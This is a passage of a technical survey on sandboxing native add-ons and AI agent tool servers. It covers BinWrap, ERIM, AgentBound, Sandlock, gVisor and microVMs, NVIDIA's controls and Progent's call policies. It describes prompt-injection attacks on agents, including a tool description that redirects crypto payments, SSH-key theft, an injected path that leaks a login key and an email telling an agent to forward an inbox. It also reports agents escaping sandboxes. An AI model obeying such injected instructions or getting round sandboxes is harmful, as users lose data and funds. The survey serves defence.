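A seccomp filter can refuse a whole system call, but some of these rules depend on details that it cannot check. BinWrap checks those details in the wrapper library, around the C library's functions. An attacker could bypass these checks by reaching a system call instruction without going through the wrapper. To prevent this, BinWrap bans such instructions in the add-on and hides the C library's location, so these checks also depend partly on hidden addresses.

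Christou and colleagues state that native add-ons don't really need `fork` and `execve`. But the 20 add-ons in their evaluation include pty.js, which provides terminals for other programs, and syncrunner, which runs a program and returns its output. Both would seem to need new processes, and the paper does not explain how they worked under BinWrap.

### Four exploits in known vulnerabilities

To test BinWrap's security, the team wrote exploits for four published vulnerabilities, modelled on publicly available attacks:

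| Package | Flaw | Aim of the exploit | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| node-sass (style sheets) | Use of memory after its release | Read memory outside the add-on | Protection keys |
| picha (images) | Heap overflow | Corrupt memory outside the add-on | Protection keys |
| node-libcurl (downloads) | Stack overflow | Run a command | seccomp filter |
| png-img (PNG images) | Overflow in the calculation of the image's size | Run a command | seccomp filter |

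BinWrap contained all four attacks. In the two that tried to run a command, the exploit had already taken control of the add-on, and the filter then blocked the system call for starting a program. Both exploits used a C library function whose location BinWrap is designed to hide, so the tests suggest the filter can still help after an attacker has learned an address.

The sample contains only four exploits, each with one fixed aim, and none was designed to defeat BinWrap itself, for instance by searching for the hidden code. An attacker who controls png-img can still return a false picture or use any of the 93 permitted system calls.

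BinWrap may also fail to keep a server running. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a forbidden access raises the same signal as any other invalid memory access, and this signal normally ends the whole process. An attacker who can make the decoder touch Node's memory may therefore crash the tool server, even without being able to read anything.

### Overhead on package test suites

Christou and colleagues started with 5,073 packages that use NAN. They discarded duplicates, packages that needed manual work to install, and packages without tests that ran as supplied, which left 400. They chose the 20 add-ons from these, partly for popularity and partly for compatibility with BinWrap, so the results can't show how many ordinary add-ons BinWrap would break.

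Each package's test suite ran 100 times on Node.js 8.9.4, with and without BinWrap. The overhead ranged from 0.71% to 10.4%. The overhead of Mir's checks grows with the number of permissions, and most of the overhead on the compiled side comes from passing work between threads. Changing the PKRU register took negligible time.

These tests mostly run JavaScript and call native code only occasionally. To measure the hand-over alone, the team timed 100 million calls to a function that only adds one to a variable. With a futex, the usual Linux method of putting a waiting thread to sleep and waking it, the overhead was 240 times the running time without threads. It fell to 80 times when the waiting thread kept checking a shared variable instead, but this keeps a processor core busy during the wait.

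### How the overhead depends on the work per call

The two results fit together because the cost of a hand-over is roughly fixed. If a hand-over takes time h and the program does work of length w for each native call, including the JavaScript between calls, then

relative overhead ≈ h / w

Suppose the trivial function takes 2 nanoseconds. This is an assumption, since the paper gives only ratios. A hand-over would then take about 160 nanoseconds with constant checking and 480 with a futex:

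| Work per native call | Overhead with constant checking | Overhead with a futex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 µs | 160% | 480% |
| 1 µs | 16% | 48% |
| 10 µs | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 1 ms | 0.016% | 0.048% |

An add-on that decodes a whole picture in one call belongs near the bottom of the table. But if the converter then fetched each pixel of a 1,000 × 1,000 picture from the add-on with a separate call, the million hand-overs would take 0.16 to 0.48 seconds.

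The team also ran three stress tests with very frequent calls. In one, the program made 50 million calls to a counting function of about 300 instructions. At one instruction per clock cycle, each call would do about 0.1 microseconds of work on their 2.8 GHz processor, so BinWrap could easily more than double the running time. A developer considering BinWrap should therefore find out how often the application calls the add-on, because the 0.71% to 10.4% overhead applies only to programs that call native code fairly rarely.

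### How ERIM avoids the thread hand-over

ERIM, the system by Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, also uses protection keys but stays in the same thread. It divides a process into a trusted component, which has private memory, and an untrusted one. The two components switch through a short piece of code named a call gate, which works as follows:

1. It sets the PKRU register to allow access to the private memory.
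2. It goes straight to a fixed entry point in the trusted component.
3. When the trusted component finishes, it sets the register to deny access.
4. It checks that the register really denies access, and ends the program if not.

The final check guards against a hijacked component jumping into the middle of the gate with a different register value. ERIM also scans code before letting a page become executable. Every WRPKRU must lead directly to an approved entry point or to a check like the one in step 4. ERIM applies this rule to all the code in the process, so it doesn't need to hide anything from the untrusted component.

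A switch added 55 to 80 clock cycles to a function call, or about 21 to 31 nanoseconds. In a test on Node.js with SQLite, a database library written in C, ERIM treated Node.js as trusted and SQLite as untrusted. This took 437 lines of additional code. Across 32 database tests, the average overhead was 4.3%. It was about 3% in tests with roughly a million switches per second and reached 15.4% in one with over eight million.

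ERIM's speed came with weaker protection. In the Node.js test, it kept SQLite from writing to Node's memory but not from reading it, so a flaw in SQLite could still leak a password. The prototype also restricted only the system calls that can make memory executable. The paper explains how to limit other calls by checking the PKRU register on each call, but standard seccomp filters cannot read that register. BinWrap's separate thread is slower, but it can use an ordinary seccomp filter.

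ERIM also points out that in a multithreaded program, the trusted component needs a private stack, because an untrusted thread could otherwise read or change its data while it runs. BinWrap's gateways run Node's functions on the add-on's own stack and clean it up afterwards. If the add-on has started a second thread, which BinWrap allows, that thread may be able to read or change the data before the cleanup.

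### Hodor, Cerberus and PKRU-Safe

Hedayati, Gravani and colleagues (2019) designed Hodor for libraries that handle fast network or storage traffic. It protects such a library's data from the application that calls it, whereas with a PNG decoder the application needs protection from the library. Users of the University of Rochester's code must also build and boot a modified Linux kernel.

Cerberus provides functions for securing other systems based on protection keys, such as ERIM and Hodor, and includes a kernel monitor that checks system calls. PKRU-Safe controls which data the safe and unsafe parts of a program may share. It does not address misused system calls or stray unlocking instructions, and Christou and colleagues suggest combining it with BinWrap.

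They compare the systems as follows:

| Property | ERIM | Hodor | Cerberus | PKRU-Safe | BinWrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without kernel changes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restricts system calls | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Completely |
| Deals with unsafe instructions | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Completely |
| Resists attacks published in 2020 | No | No | Yes, except through signal returns | No | Yes |
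| Resists attacks published in 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overhead | Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings come from BinWrap's own developers, who did not test the systems side by side. At least one is disputable. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues describe a version of ERIM that runs on an unmodified Linux kernel, using a separate process to watch for attempts to make memory executable. That version makes such operations about ten times slower, but programs rarely need them. (The published measurements come from a version with a small kernel change.)

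Saying that BinWrap "completely" handles unsafe instructions is also generous, because it checks only the add-on and hides the other executable pages, whereas ERIM checks every executable page in the process. BinWrap's overhead is "low" on the package test suites but not on programs that make frequent native calls.

### What BinWrap leaves exposed

BinWrap's threat model excludes add-ons written to evade it. Brown CS's *BinWrap*, the university's announcement of the work, suggests a broader scope by listing vulnerabilities that attackers insert on purpose among the threats. BinWrap may well limit the effects of a deliberate overflow that looks accidental.

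The gateways are a risk even when the add-on's author is honest. A Node.js function called by the decoder runs with full access to Node's memory and uses whatever arguments it receives. A hijacked decoder could pass a false pointer or length and make Node.js damage its own data. The bugs in V8's heap sandbox were of this kind. Christou and colleagues describe how the 122 gateways change access rights, but they don't describe any checks on the arguments.

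The number of keys limits how many add-ons BinWrap can isolate from one another. Ordinary memory uses one of the 16 keys, Linux uses another for execute-only pages, and Node's memory needs a third, which leaves 13. No npm package in the team's survey had more than ten native dependencies, but a large application can use many such packages. Several add-ons could share a key, though a flaw in one would then endanger the others. The libmpk software can simulate additional keys.

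BinWrap can also interfere with other protections. Intel processors have a feature that restricts where indirect jumps can land, and most Ubuntu libraries contain markers for it. Sysfilter could not handle the file layout that these markers produce, so Christou and colleagues removed the markers by recompiling every library that Node.js loads.

The biggest practical obstacle to using BinWrap is that it modifies internal functions of Node.js 8.9.4, and Node.js has since reached version 26. Christou and colleagues expect the design to work with Node-API too, but built it only for NAN. A port would also have to handle newer kernel features such as io_uring, a fast interface for input and output. According to the Linux kernel documentation, memory accesses through io_uring may not follow the protection-key settings of the requesting thread.

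### Protection keys since 2024

Ntousakis, who helped develop BinWrap, describes it again in his 2024 thesis, using the same version of Node.js and reporting the same results. There seems to be no published version for a current Node.js release. Newer research has used protection keys for other purposes or looked for replacements.

*Telepathic Datacenters* (2024) presents RPCool, which lets programs send each other requests through shared memory. While a program handles a sandboxed request, it gives up access to its private memory. If a bad pointer in the request leads outside the shared area, the program catches the resulting signal and sends a reply instead of crashing. A similar approach might keep a tool server running after a failed attack on its decoder, although the server would also have to clean up whatever the decoder left unfinished.

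*TME-Box* (2024) replaces protection keys with another Intel feature, which encrypts different parts of memory with different keys. It can separate individual cache lines, usually 64 bytes each, instead of whole pages. It also allows more isolated components than protection keys do, which could ease the shortage of protection keys in an application with many add-ons.

*Safe Sharing of Fast Kernel-Bypass I/O Among Nontrusting Applications* (2025) builds on Hodor to let applications that don't trust each other share fast devices. Its modified Linux 5.4 kernel delays signals while a thread is inside a protected library, so that an application cannot use a signal handler to bypass the protection. The kernel also does not end a process during that time, because that could leave the library's shared data half-changed. BinWrap needs no kernel changes, but it must keep system call instructions out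 of the decoder's reach to guard against misuse of signals.

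## Containers, virtual machines and process sandboxes for agent tools

BinWrap has to modify Node.js because the PNG decoder and the application share one process. An AI agent and its local tool server already run in separate processes, so the application running the agent can sandbox the whole server without changing its code. The decoder then has the same permissions as the rest of the server. If an attacker takes over the decoder, the damage depends on how much narrower those permissions are than Alice's.

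### What each boundary shares with the host

A restricted process is an ordinary process with fewer rights, limited for instance by Landlock rules and a seccomp filter. It uses the host's kernel and file system, but the kernel blocks its access to most files.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the system. Linux namespaces give it separate files, network connections and process lists, while control groups limit its memory and processor time. Its files usually come from an image, a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let an attacker escape the container.

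A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. Code inside makes its system calls to that kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel still has to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, uses a very small monitor and a minimal kernel to start faster and leave less to attack.

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers microVMs stronger than containers for this reason, but he does not extend the claim to every sandbox that shares a kernel. He thinks the comparison between microVMs and Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism that enforces a policy inside the kernel, depends on the threat model and needs a separate study.

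Google's gVisor is an option between standard containers and virtual machines. It runs a second kernel as an ordinary program, and this kernel handles most of a container's system calls to limit the container's contact with the host's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of full virtualisation because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so some programs that work in Docker do not work in gVisor.

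### Start-up times

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give rounded start-up times for each type of boundary:

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What the protection relies on | Start-up | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | Kernel and permitted files | Host kernel and the program that sets the limits | 6 ms | Short commands on a developer's computer |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | Host kernel and Docker | 300 ms | Server software |
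| Container with gVisor | Part of the kernel's functions | gVisor and the host kernel | 200 ms | Platforms that run untrusted containers |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Hardware | Virtual machine monitor, the host kernel's virtualisation code and the processor | 100 ms | Cloud functions and hosted agent sandboxes |

Wang and Zheng describe measuring only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other two figures are rough guides. Start-up times also depend on what a sandbox loads. *Readie* (2026) attributes long delays in agent sandboxes to preparing libraries and data. Its system restores snapshots of sandboxes that already have these in memory, which shortened start-up and total running time in a test on 15,000 scripts.

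A tool server usually starts once and stays running, so a 300-millisecond startup delay hardly matters. The delay matters more if an agent starts a new sandbox for every command. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add nine seconds per minute and Sandlock less than 0.2 seconds.

Some isolation boundaries also slow a program after it has started. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model, so users would barely notice the network delay.

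### AgentBound's capabilities

AgentBound, the system by Bühler and colleagues, uses containers to restrict MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a machine-readable list of the capabilities it needs. The list can contain 18 capabilities:

| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, list or control processes |
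| Network | Make outgoing connections, accept incoming ones, use Bluetooth |
| Devices | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to it |

The team derived this list from 16 uses of AI agents in the research literature. They matched each use to Android permissions, compared the result with macOS's permission system, and removed permissions that make sense only on phones. They then added capabilities that desktop programs need, such as environment variables.

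A simplified manifest for the image converter might look like this:

```
{
  "description": "Converts PNG images to other formats",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The manifest doesn't name a folder, because the author can't know where Alice keeps her pictures. The user supplies that detail when the agent starts the server:

1. The agent reads the manifest and turns each capability into a concrete permission. A file capability becomes a folder with read-only or read-write access, and a network capability becomes an exact web address.
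2. The user approves or refuses each permission in a dialog.
3. AgentBound starts the server in a container with the approved permissions. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest does not cover, such as access to environment variables, AgentBound aborts.

Developers can declare fixed permissions in the manifest, such as access to the single address that a weather server contacts. Permissions that differ from run to run need fresh consent each time.

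### How AgentBound enforces permissions

AgentBound uses a different part of the container for each kind of permission.

Docker makes approved folders visible inside the container by mounting them. The converter could have read-only access to Alice's downloads and write access to a separate output folder. Alice's login keys are not in the container's file system.

For environment variables, AgentBound sets only those that the user has approved.

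To restrict network access, a start-up script uses the Linux tool iptables to add firewall rules to the container. These rules allow connections to the approved addresses and block all others. The script needs permission to change the firewall, but it must give up that permission before it starts the server so that the server can't undo the rules.

The other capabilities are less developed. On Linux and macOS, AgentBound could mount a camera or microphone into the container, but could only grant full access or none. Finer control over devices, location, notifications and the clipboard would need a trusted companion program on the host.

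### How accurate the generated manifests are

Most existing MCP servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built a tool that writes one from the server's code and documentation. The language model GPT-5 mini drafts five manifests, and the larger GPT-5 merges them after checking the code. They ran the tool on 296 of the 300 MCP servers with the most stars on GitHub; the other four were unavailable or corrupted. According to the generated manifests, 83.1% of the servers connect to the network, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% write them.

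The paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests are correct, but this figure rests on only 21 verdicts. The team sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. The paper's percentages correspond to 17 manifests accepted, four rejected and four still under discussion. Excluding those under discussion, 17 of 21 were accepted, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 92%. Developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

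None of the developers reported a missing capability. Their objections were about excess permissions, such as file access for a server that only contacts a web service.

As a second check, two of the authors wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%), and 28 matched exactly. This percentage overstates how well the tool works, because most servers need only about three of the 17 capabilities tested, so a blank manifest would already agree on roughly four fifths of the entries. Of the 29 errors, 23 were capabilities the tool missed and six were unnecessary ones it added. A missed capability makes the server fail until somebody corrects the manifest, while an unnecessary one gives an attacker an extra capability to use.

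### The malicious servers tested

The team first wrote a server that steals SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. Without AgentBound, the server read a key and sent it over the network. When AgentBound blocked only network access, the server could still read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted file access, the server could not read the key.

They then tested four servers from a public dataset of attacks:

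| Server | What the attack does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Replaces the address of Google's service with the attacker's | Blocked |
| Weather | Replaces the address of the weather service | Blocked |
| Time | Uses its description to make the model redirect cryptocurrency payments sent through another tool | Not blocked |
| WeChat | Lets an attacker insert commands into a database query | Not blocked |

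AgentBound missed the attacks involving the time server and the WeChat server because they use only permitted resources. The time server's description is text, and the payment goes through a tool allowed to make payments. The WeChat server needs access to its database to work.

Another ten servers came from a public security challenge. AgentBound blocked the attacks in six, missed those in three, and partly blocked those in the tenth, which combines several attacks. Across both public collections, it fully blocked the attacks in eight of 14 servers.

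These tests favoured AgentBound in one respect. The manifests for the four servers in the table came from the original, harmless versions, and the researchers wrote the others by hand. The results therefore show how well AgentBound contains a harmless server that later becomes malicious, but not how it would handle a hostile author who declares every capability the attack needs and persuades the user to approve them.

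Running five servers in containers added 89 to 433 milliseconds to their start-up times, depending on the server and the machine. Once the servers were running, reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable or fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux.

### Installation before the firewall

AgentBound's start-up script has to download the server's package from npm or PyPI, Python's package registry, so it restricts the network only after installing the package.

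AgentBound's network rules therefore do not apply to npm's installation scripts. Docker normally mounts folders and sets environment variables when it starts a container, so a malicious installation script could read Alice's pictures or an access key and send them anywhere. AgentBound still prevents the script from reading the rest of her files.

A host application could close this gap by installing the package in a temporary container with no access to the user's folders or secrets, saving the result as an image, and starting the server from that image with the network rules already in place. As a further restriction, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends allowing packages only from vetted repositories and blocking installation from arbitrary web addresses.

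### Host names that AgentBound looks up once

Users approve host names, but the firewall rules use IP addresses, so AgentBound looks up the addresses for each approved name after installation and adds them to the rules.

If the image converter downloads pictures from a site that later moves to a new IP address, the firewall will block the connection until the server restarts. If someone else takes over the old address, the converter could connect to their machine.

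An attacker who controls a host name can make it point to a harmless address during the check and to a machine on the user's private network afterwards. Looking up the name only once prevents this, which is also why Sandlock fixes addresses at the start.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a way to follow address changes without letting a hostname redirect a connection to a private address. A program on the host, rather than the sandboxed code, looks up the name for each connection, rejects private addresses, and connects to the exact address it checked.

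### Why an address-level allowlist is too coarse

A firewall rule that names an IP address and a port, like NatiSand's rules for curl, also permits any other website that shares them, even when the addresses are up to date. Wang and Zheng describe a program that legitimately calls OpenAI's service on port 443 but can also reach an attacker's service through the same address.

A rule for an exact host name is narrower, but it still covers everything at that host. If Alice lets the converter fetch pictures from a file-sharing site, it could also upload her private pictures to an attacker's account there. The download and the upload use the same host name and port, but they differ in the HTTP request, the message that a program sends to a web server. Each request contains a method, normally GET to fetch something or POST to submit data, and a path that identifies the page or file.

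A rule could therefore allow GET requests for paths under `/alice/photos` on that host and refuse everything else. This would stop the upload, but the converter could still send small amounts of data in the path or other parts of a permitted request. Ghosh's system also restricts which hosts an agent contacts without checking what it sends them.

### How Sandlock combines fixed rules with a supervisor

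Sandlock is a process sandbox for Linux that can enforce rules on HTTP requests. It needs neither administrator rights nor a container image. It uses Landlock and a seccomp filter for rules that can be set in advance, such as which folders a program may read, and the kernel enforces these directly. A supervisor process outside the sandbox makes the decisions that depend on what the program does.

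The supervisor relies on a seccomp feature called user notification, which pauses a system call and asks another process what to do. For a connection to a particular host, this works as follows:

1. The sandboxed program calls `connect`. The kernel pauses the calling thread and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory into its own.
3. It compares this copy with the list of permitted addresses.
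4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the program's socket and makes the connection itself, using the checked copy. If not, the program gets an error.

The kernel never rereads the address from the program's memory, so another thread cannot change it after the check. The supervisor also checks calls that send data, including UDP messages that each carry their own destination address.

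To apply HTTP rules, the supervisor redirects the connection to a proxy, a program that forwards only the requests the rules allow. Most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy can read the method and path of an encrypted request only if the sandboxed program trusts a certificate issued by Sandlock. Without that certificate, Sandlock checks only addresses and ports.

Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to run if the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs.

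### Tightening the policy while a program runs

A program may need different permissions at different times. Installing a package requires the network, but running its tests afterwards may not. Sandlock lets the agent's application supply a function that receives events, such as a new program starting, and can tighten the policy while the sandbox runs. When the test program starts, the function can withdraw network access.

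The function can see the new program's name and arguments, but Wang and Zheng warn against relying on them to recognise bad programs, because an attacker can rename a tool or write another one that does the same thing. The protection comes from the permissions the function removes. To keep the arguments from changing while it reads them, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that shares the same memory. If it cannot freeze them, it refuses to start the program.

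Sandlock can also give each step of a task its own sandbox. In one example, the first step reads a private file and passes its contents to a second step that cannot open the file. Developers could use the same design against prompt injection by denying the step that reads web pages access to the network and private data. Sandlock does not check what passes between the steps, so a hijacked first step can still pass misleading data to the second.

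Sandlock can save a program's file writes in a separate place, where the user or application can inspect them and then keep or discard them. This would let Alice undo a conversion that replaced all her pictures with blank images, if somebody checked the changes before accepting them. Sandlock cannot retrieve data already sent over the network.

### Sandlock's measured cost

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one workstation with Linux 6.18. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial program, and the whole run was about 44 times faster than with Docker. The table below covers Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, and a small program that sends 256-byte messages back and forth:

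| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Slowest 1% of Redis requests take at least | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Typical round trip for a 256-byte message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

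The last row shows the overhead when the supervisor has to handle every message. This would considerably slow a program that exchanges many small messages. The extra 35 microseconds make no practical difference to a language model call, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

Sandlock's security evaluation consisted of only ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a host that was not on the allowed list. Sandlock passed all ten, but none was a realistic attack on Sandlock itself. Python, Node.js and two common development tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, but there has been no broad study of compatibility.

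Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel bugs. Its limits on memory and process count depend on the supervisor and protect less well against deliberate attacks than a container's control groups do. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend microVMs for services that run hostile code from many customers on the same machine.

### Separate file limits for each tool

One tool server can offer many tools, which may need different files. If the server's container mounts a whole folder, all of those tools can access that folder.

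In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that could read files outside their stated purpose. They found one in Anthropic's Git server, which lets an agent work with a source code repository. The tool that prepares files for the next commit accepted files from outside the repository, and another tool would then display their contents. An attacker who influenced the file path through prompt injection could make the server reveal a login key. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

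The team used a language model to propose which folders each tool should be able to read and write. They first ran the attack without a sandbox to see whether it revealed a planted secret. Next, they made a normal request inside a macOS Seatbelt sandbox with the proposed limits to see whether the tool still worked. Finally, they repeated the attack inside the sandbox.

In 150 confirmed cases, the attack worked without the sandbox and failed inside it, while the normal request succeeded. This shows that narrow file limits can work for many real tools. The count does not give a success rate for the sandbox, because a case was confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack. The team also did not measure how often the proposed limits were right, and one successful request does not prove that a tool will work for all its users.

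### Keeping access keys out of the sandbox

Many tools need an access key for an online service. Programmers usually pass keys in environment variables to avoid saving them in files, and AgentBound does the same. This limits which servers receive a key, but a server that receives one can copy it.

The risk is greater for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, because a single command prints all its environment variables. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, tested agents for six months and found access keys in environment variables, configuration files and command histories. The team often got agents to include keys in their chat replies, even when network restrictions prevented it from sending the keys out directly.

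NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived keys in a dedicated store outside the agent's environment. If a task needs a key, the store should issue one that works only for that task and expires soon afterwards.

Ghosh's system keeps the real key out of the sandbox. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM without a network card, so every connection must go through a proxy on the host machine. The agent puts a placeholder in its requests instead of the key. If a request goes to the host for which the user supplied the key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified header field. It blocks the placeholder elsewhere in the traffic it can read, and removes the real key from any reply that contains it.

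An attacker who controls the agent cannot steal the key for later use, but during the job they can still use it for anything the service permits, which may include deleting files.

The software is an early version from a small developer. It passed 13 tests on a real virtual machine but does not yet use the extra restrictions Firecracker offers for its own process on the host.

### The controls NVIDIA requires

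In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* set out three controls that the Red Team considers mandatory for agents that run code:

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known, approved places | An attacker could otherwise send data out or control the machine remotely |
| Block writes outside the agent's working folder | Some files elsewhere, such as shell settings, contain commands that run automatically |
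| Block writes to the agent's configuration files everywhere | These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox |

The third control applies even inside the working folder. An MCP configuration file contains the command that starts a tool server. If a hijacked tool can change that command, the agent's application may run the attacker's program with all of Alice's permissions the next time it starts. NVIDIA therefore wants only the user to edit such files, by hand. The agent should not be able to change them even with the user's approval.

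A second list of recommended controls includes keeping keys away from the agent, blocking reads outside the working folder, giving the sandbox its own kernel, and regularly deleting and recreating the sandbox so that old keys and code do not build up. Users should approve each exception separately. If Alice once lets an agent edit her shell settings for a good reason, an attacker could use a remembered approval to edit them later. But frequent requests can lead people to approve everything without reading, so NVIDIA suggests automatically allowing ordinary work in the working folder and blocking access to the most sensitive files without asking.

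The guidance is based on the Red Team's experience and does not report tests of how much each control helps. The team recommends enforcing the controls in the operating system because an application can check a command before it runs but cannot monitor what the command does after that, including which other programs it starts.

Relying on the model's own judgement works even less well. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten MCP servers with 122 tools and inserted malicious instructions into their tasks. A language model generated these instructions, with a plausible reason for each. The servers ran in a container that the researchers could reset after each attack, but the agents had no defences besides the model's own judgement. On average, 84.80% of the attacks succeeded against four models, including GPT-5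 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models may resist better.

### Sandboxing one tool or the whole agent

AgentBound runs each tool server in its own container so that, for example, a hostile weather server cannot access the files that a document server uses. It does not restrict the agent or its built-in tools.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes two existing systems that differ in what they sandbox. IronClaw uses a WebAssembly sandbox for tools that the agent calls directly, but not for tools on MCP servers. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, so a tool that starts another program generally stays inside it. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing everything the agent starts, because many products sandbox only shell commands and leave file editing and tool servers outside.

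A host application can run the agent in a virtual machine and each tool server in a container or restricted process inside that machine. The virtual machine protects Alice's computer, and the inner boundaries protect the tools from one another. Prasakis and Smalley (2026) report in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that agents or researchers got beyond sandboxes in 2026. These escapes are a reason to treat permitted services and shared host resources as part of the boundary.

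Many people run AI coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 of 80 respondents used these agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. He recruited mainly through his own contacts and his university, so the result may not apply to other users. Respondents complained that sandboxes took work to install and set up and that it was difficult to share files with them.

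## Policy checks on each tool call

AgentBound's manifest gives a tool server the same permissions for as long as it runs, so a prompt injection can use them as easily as Alice can. A call policy can be narrower because its rules, enforced outside the model, decide whether each tool call may run with its given arguments.

### The path of one call

Suppose Alice asks her agent to convert a picture named `beach.png`:

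1. The model writes the name of a tool, `convert_image`, and its arguments, here an input path and an output path.
2. An ordinary program, often called a gate, intercepts this request before it reaches the tool server.
3. The gate finds the rules for `convert_image` and compares the arguments with them.
4. It passes the call on, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.
5. If it refuses, it usually sends the agent an error message, so that the model can try something else.

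Prompt injection can change what the model proposes in step 1, but it cannot change the comparison in step 3.

### Why the model should not decide

Some products ask a second language model to approve each action. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why this is a weak basis for security. A model that refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the other 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

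1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 63% after 100 attempts. Real attackers can do better than chance by searching for wording that works. Nor can anyone prove that a language model will always follow a policy.

A model's verdict can also depend on which model is used and how the request is worded. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) sent each of 99 requests that a rule-based gate rejects five times to three model services. Going by the most common answer to each request, the services approved 24.2%, 4.0% and 52.5% of the requests for immediate execution. Most of the remaining answers were to seek human approval. Jing reached the services through a third-party gateway and could not confirm which models answered, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular model.

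### A rule for the image converter

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for writing policies on tool calls. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on the arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The conditions can compare values, check whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message.

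In a slightly simplified form of this language, a rule for the image converter might look like this:

```
allow convert_image when {
  input  match "^/home/alice/pictures/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.png$" and
  output match "^/home/alice/converted/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+\.jpg$"
}, fallback return "Use the picture and output folders."
```

The part in square brackets allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in the file's name. This stops an argument from using `../` to reach files outside the folder.

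Progent allows a call if

no forbid rule for the tool applies, and at least one allow rule applies

A rule applies when the arguments meet all its conditions. Progent blocks every other call, including calls to tools that have no rules. With only the rule above in force, three calls turn out as follows:

| Input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/alice/pictures/beach.png` | `/home/alice/converted/beach.jpg` | Allowed, because both paths match |
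| `/home/alice/pictures/beach.png` | `/home/alice/thesis.docx` | Blocked, because the output path does not match |
| `/home/alice/pictures/blank.png` | `/home/alice/converted/beach.jpg` | Allowed, although it replaces the converted beach picture with a blank one |

The last call falls into the semantic gap. Conditions in Progent refer only to the call's arguments, so the rule cannot take into account that `beach.jpg` already exists or that Alice wants to keep it. The rule also checks only the text of a path, not the file it leads to. If `cat.png` in the picture folder is a symbolic link to a private picture elsewhere, a call on it still matches the rule.

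Even so, conditions on arguments are much better than permission for a whole type of operation. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make this point in *PAuth* about OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's account with another service. A user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob typically has to let it make transfers in general.

### How Progent changes the rules during a task

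An agent often discovers what it needs only while working. Progent therefore asks a language model to write the first policy from the user's request and to propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes adding the three tools this requires.
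3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the policy model falls for it, it proposes adding the tool that sends email.

Progent needs a way to treat these proposals differently without relying on the policy model's judgement. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

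A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

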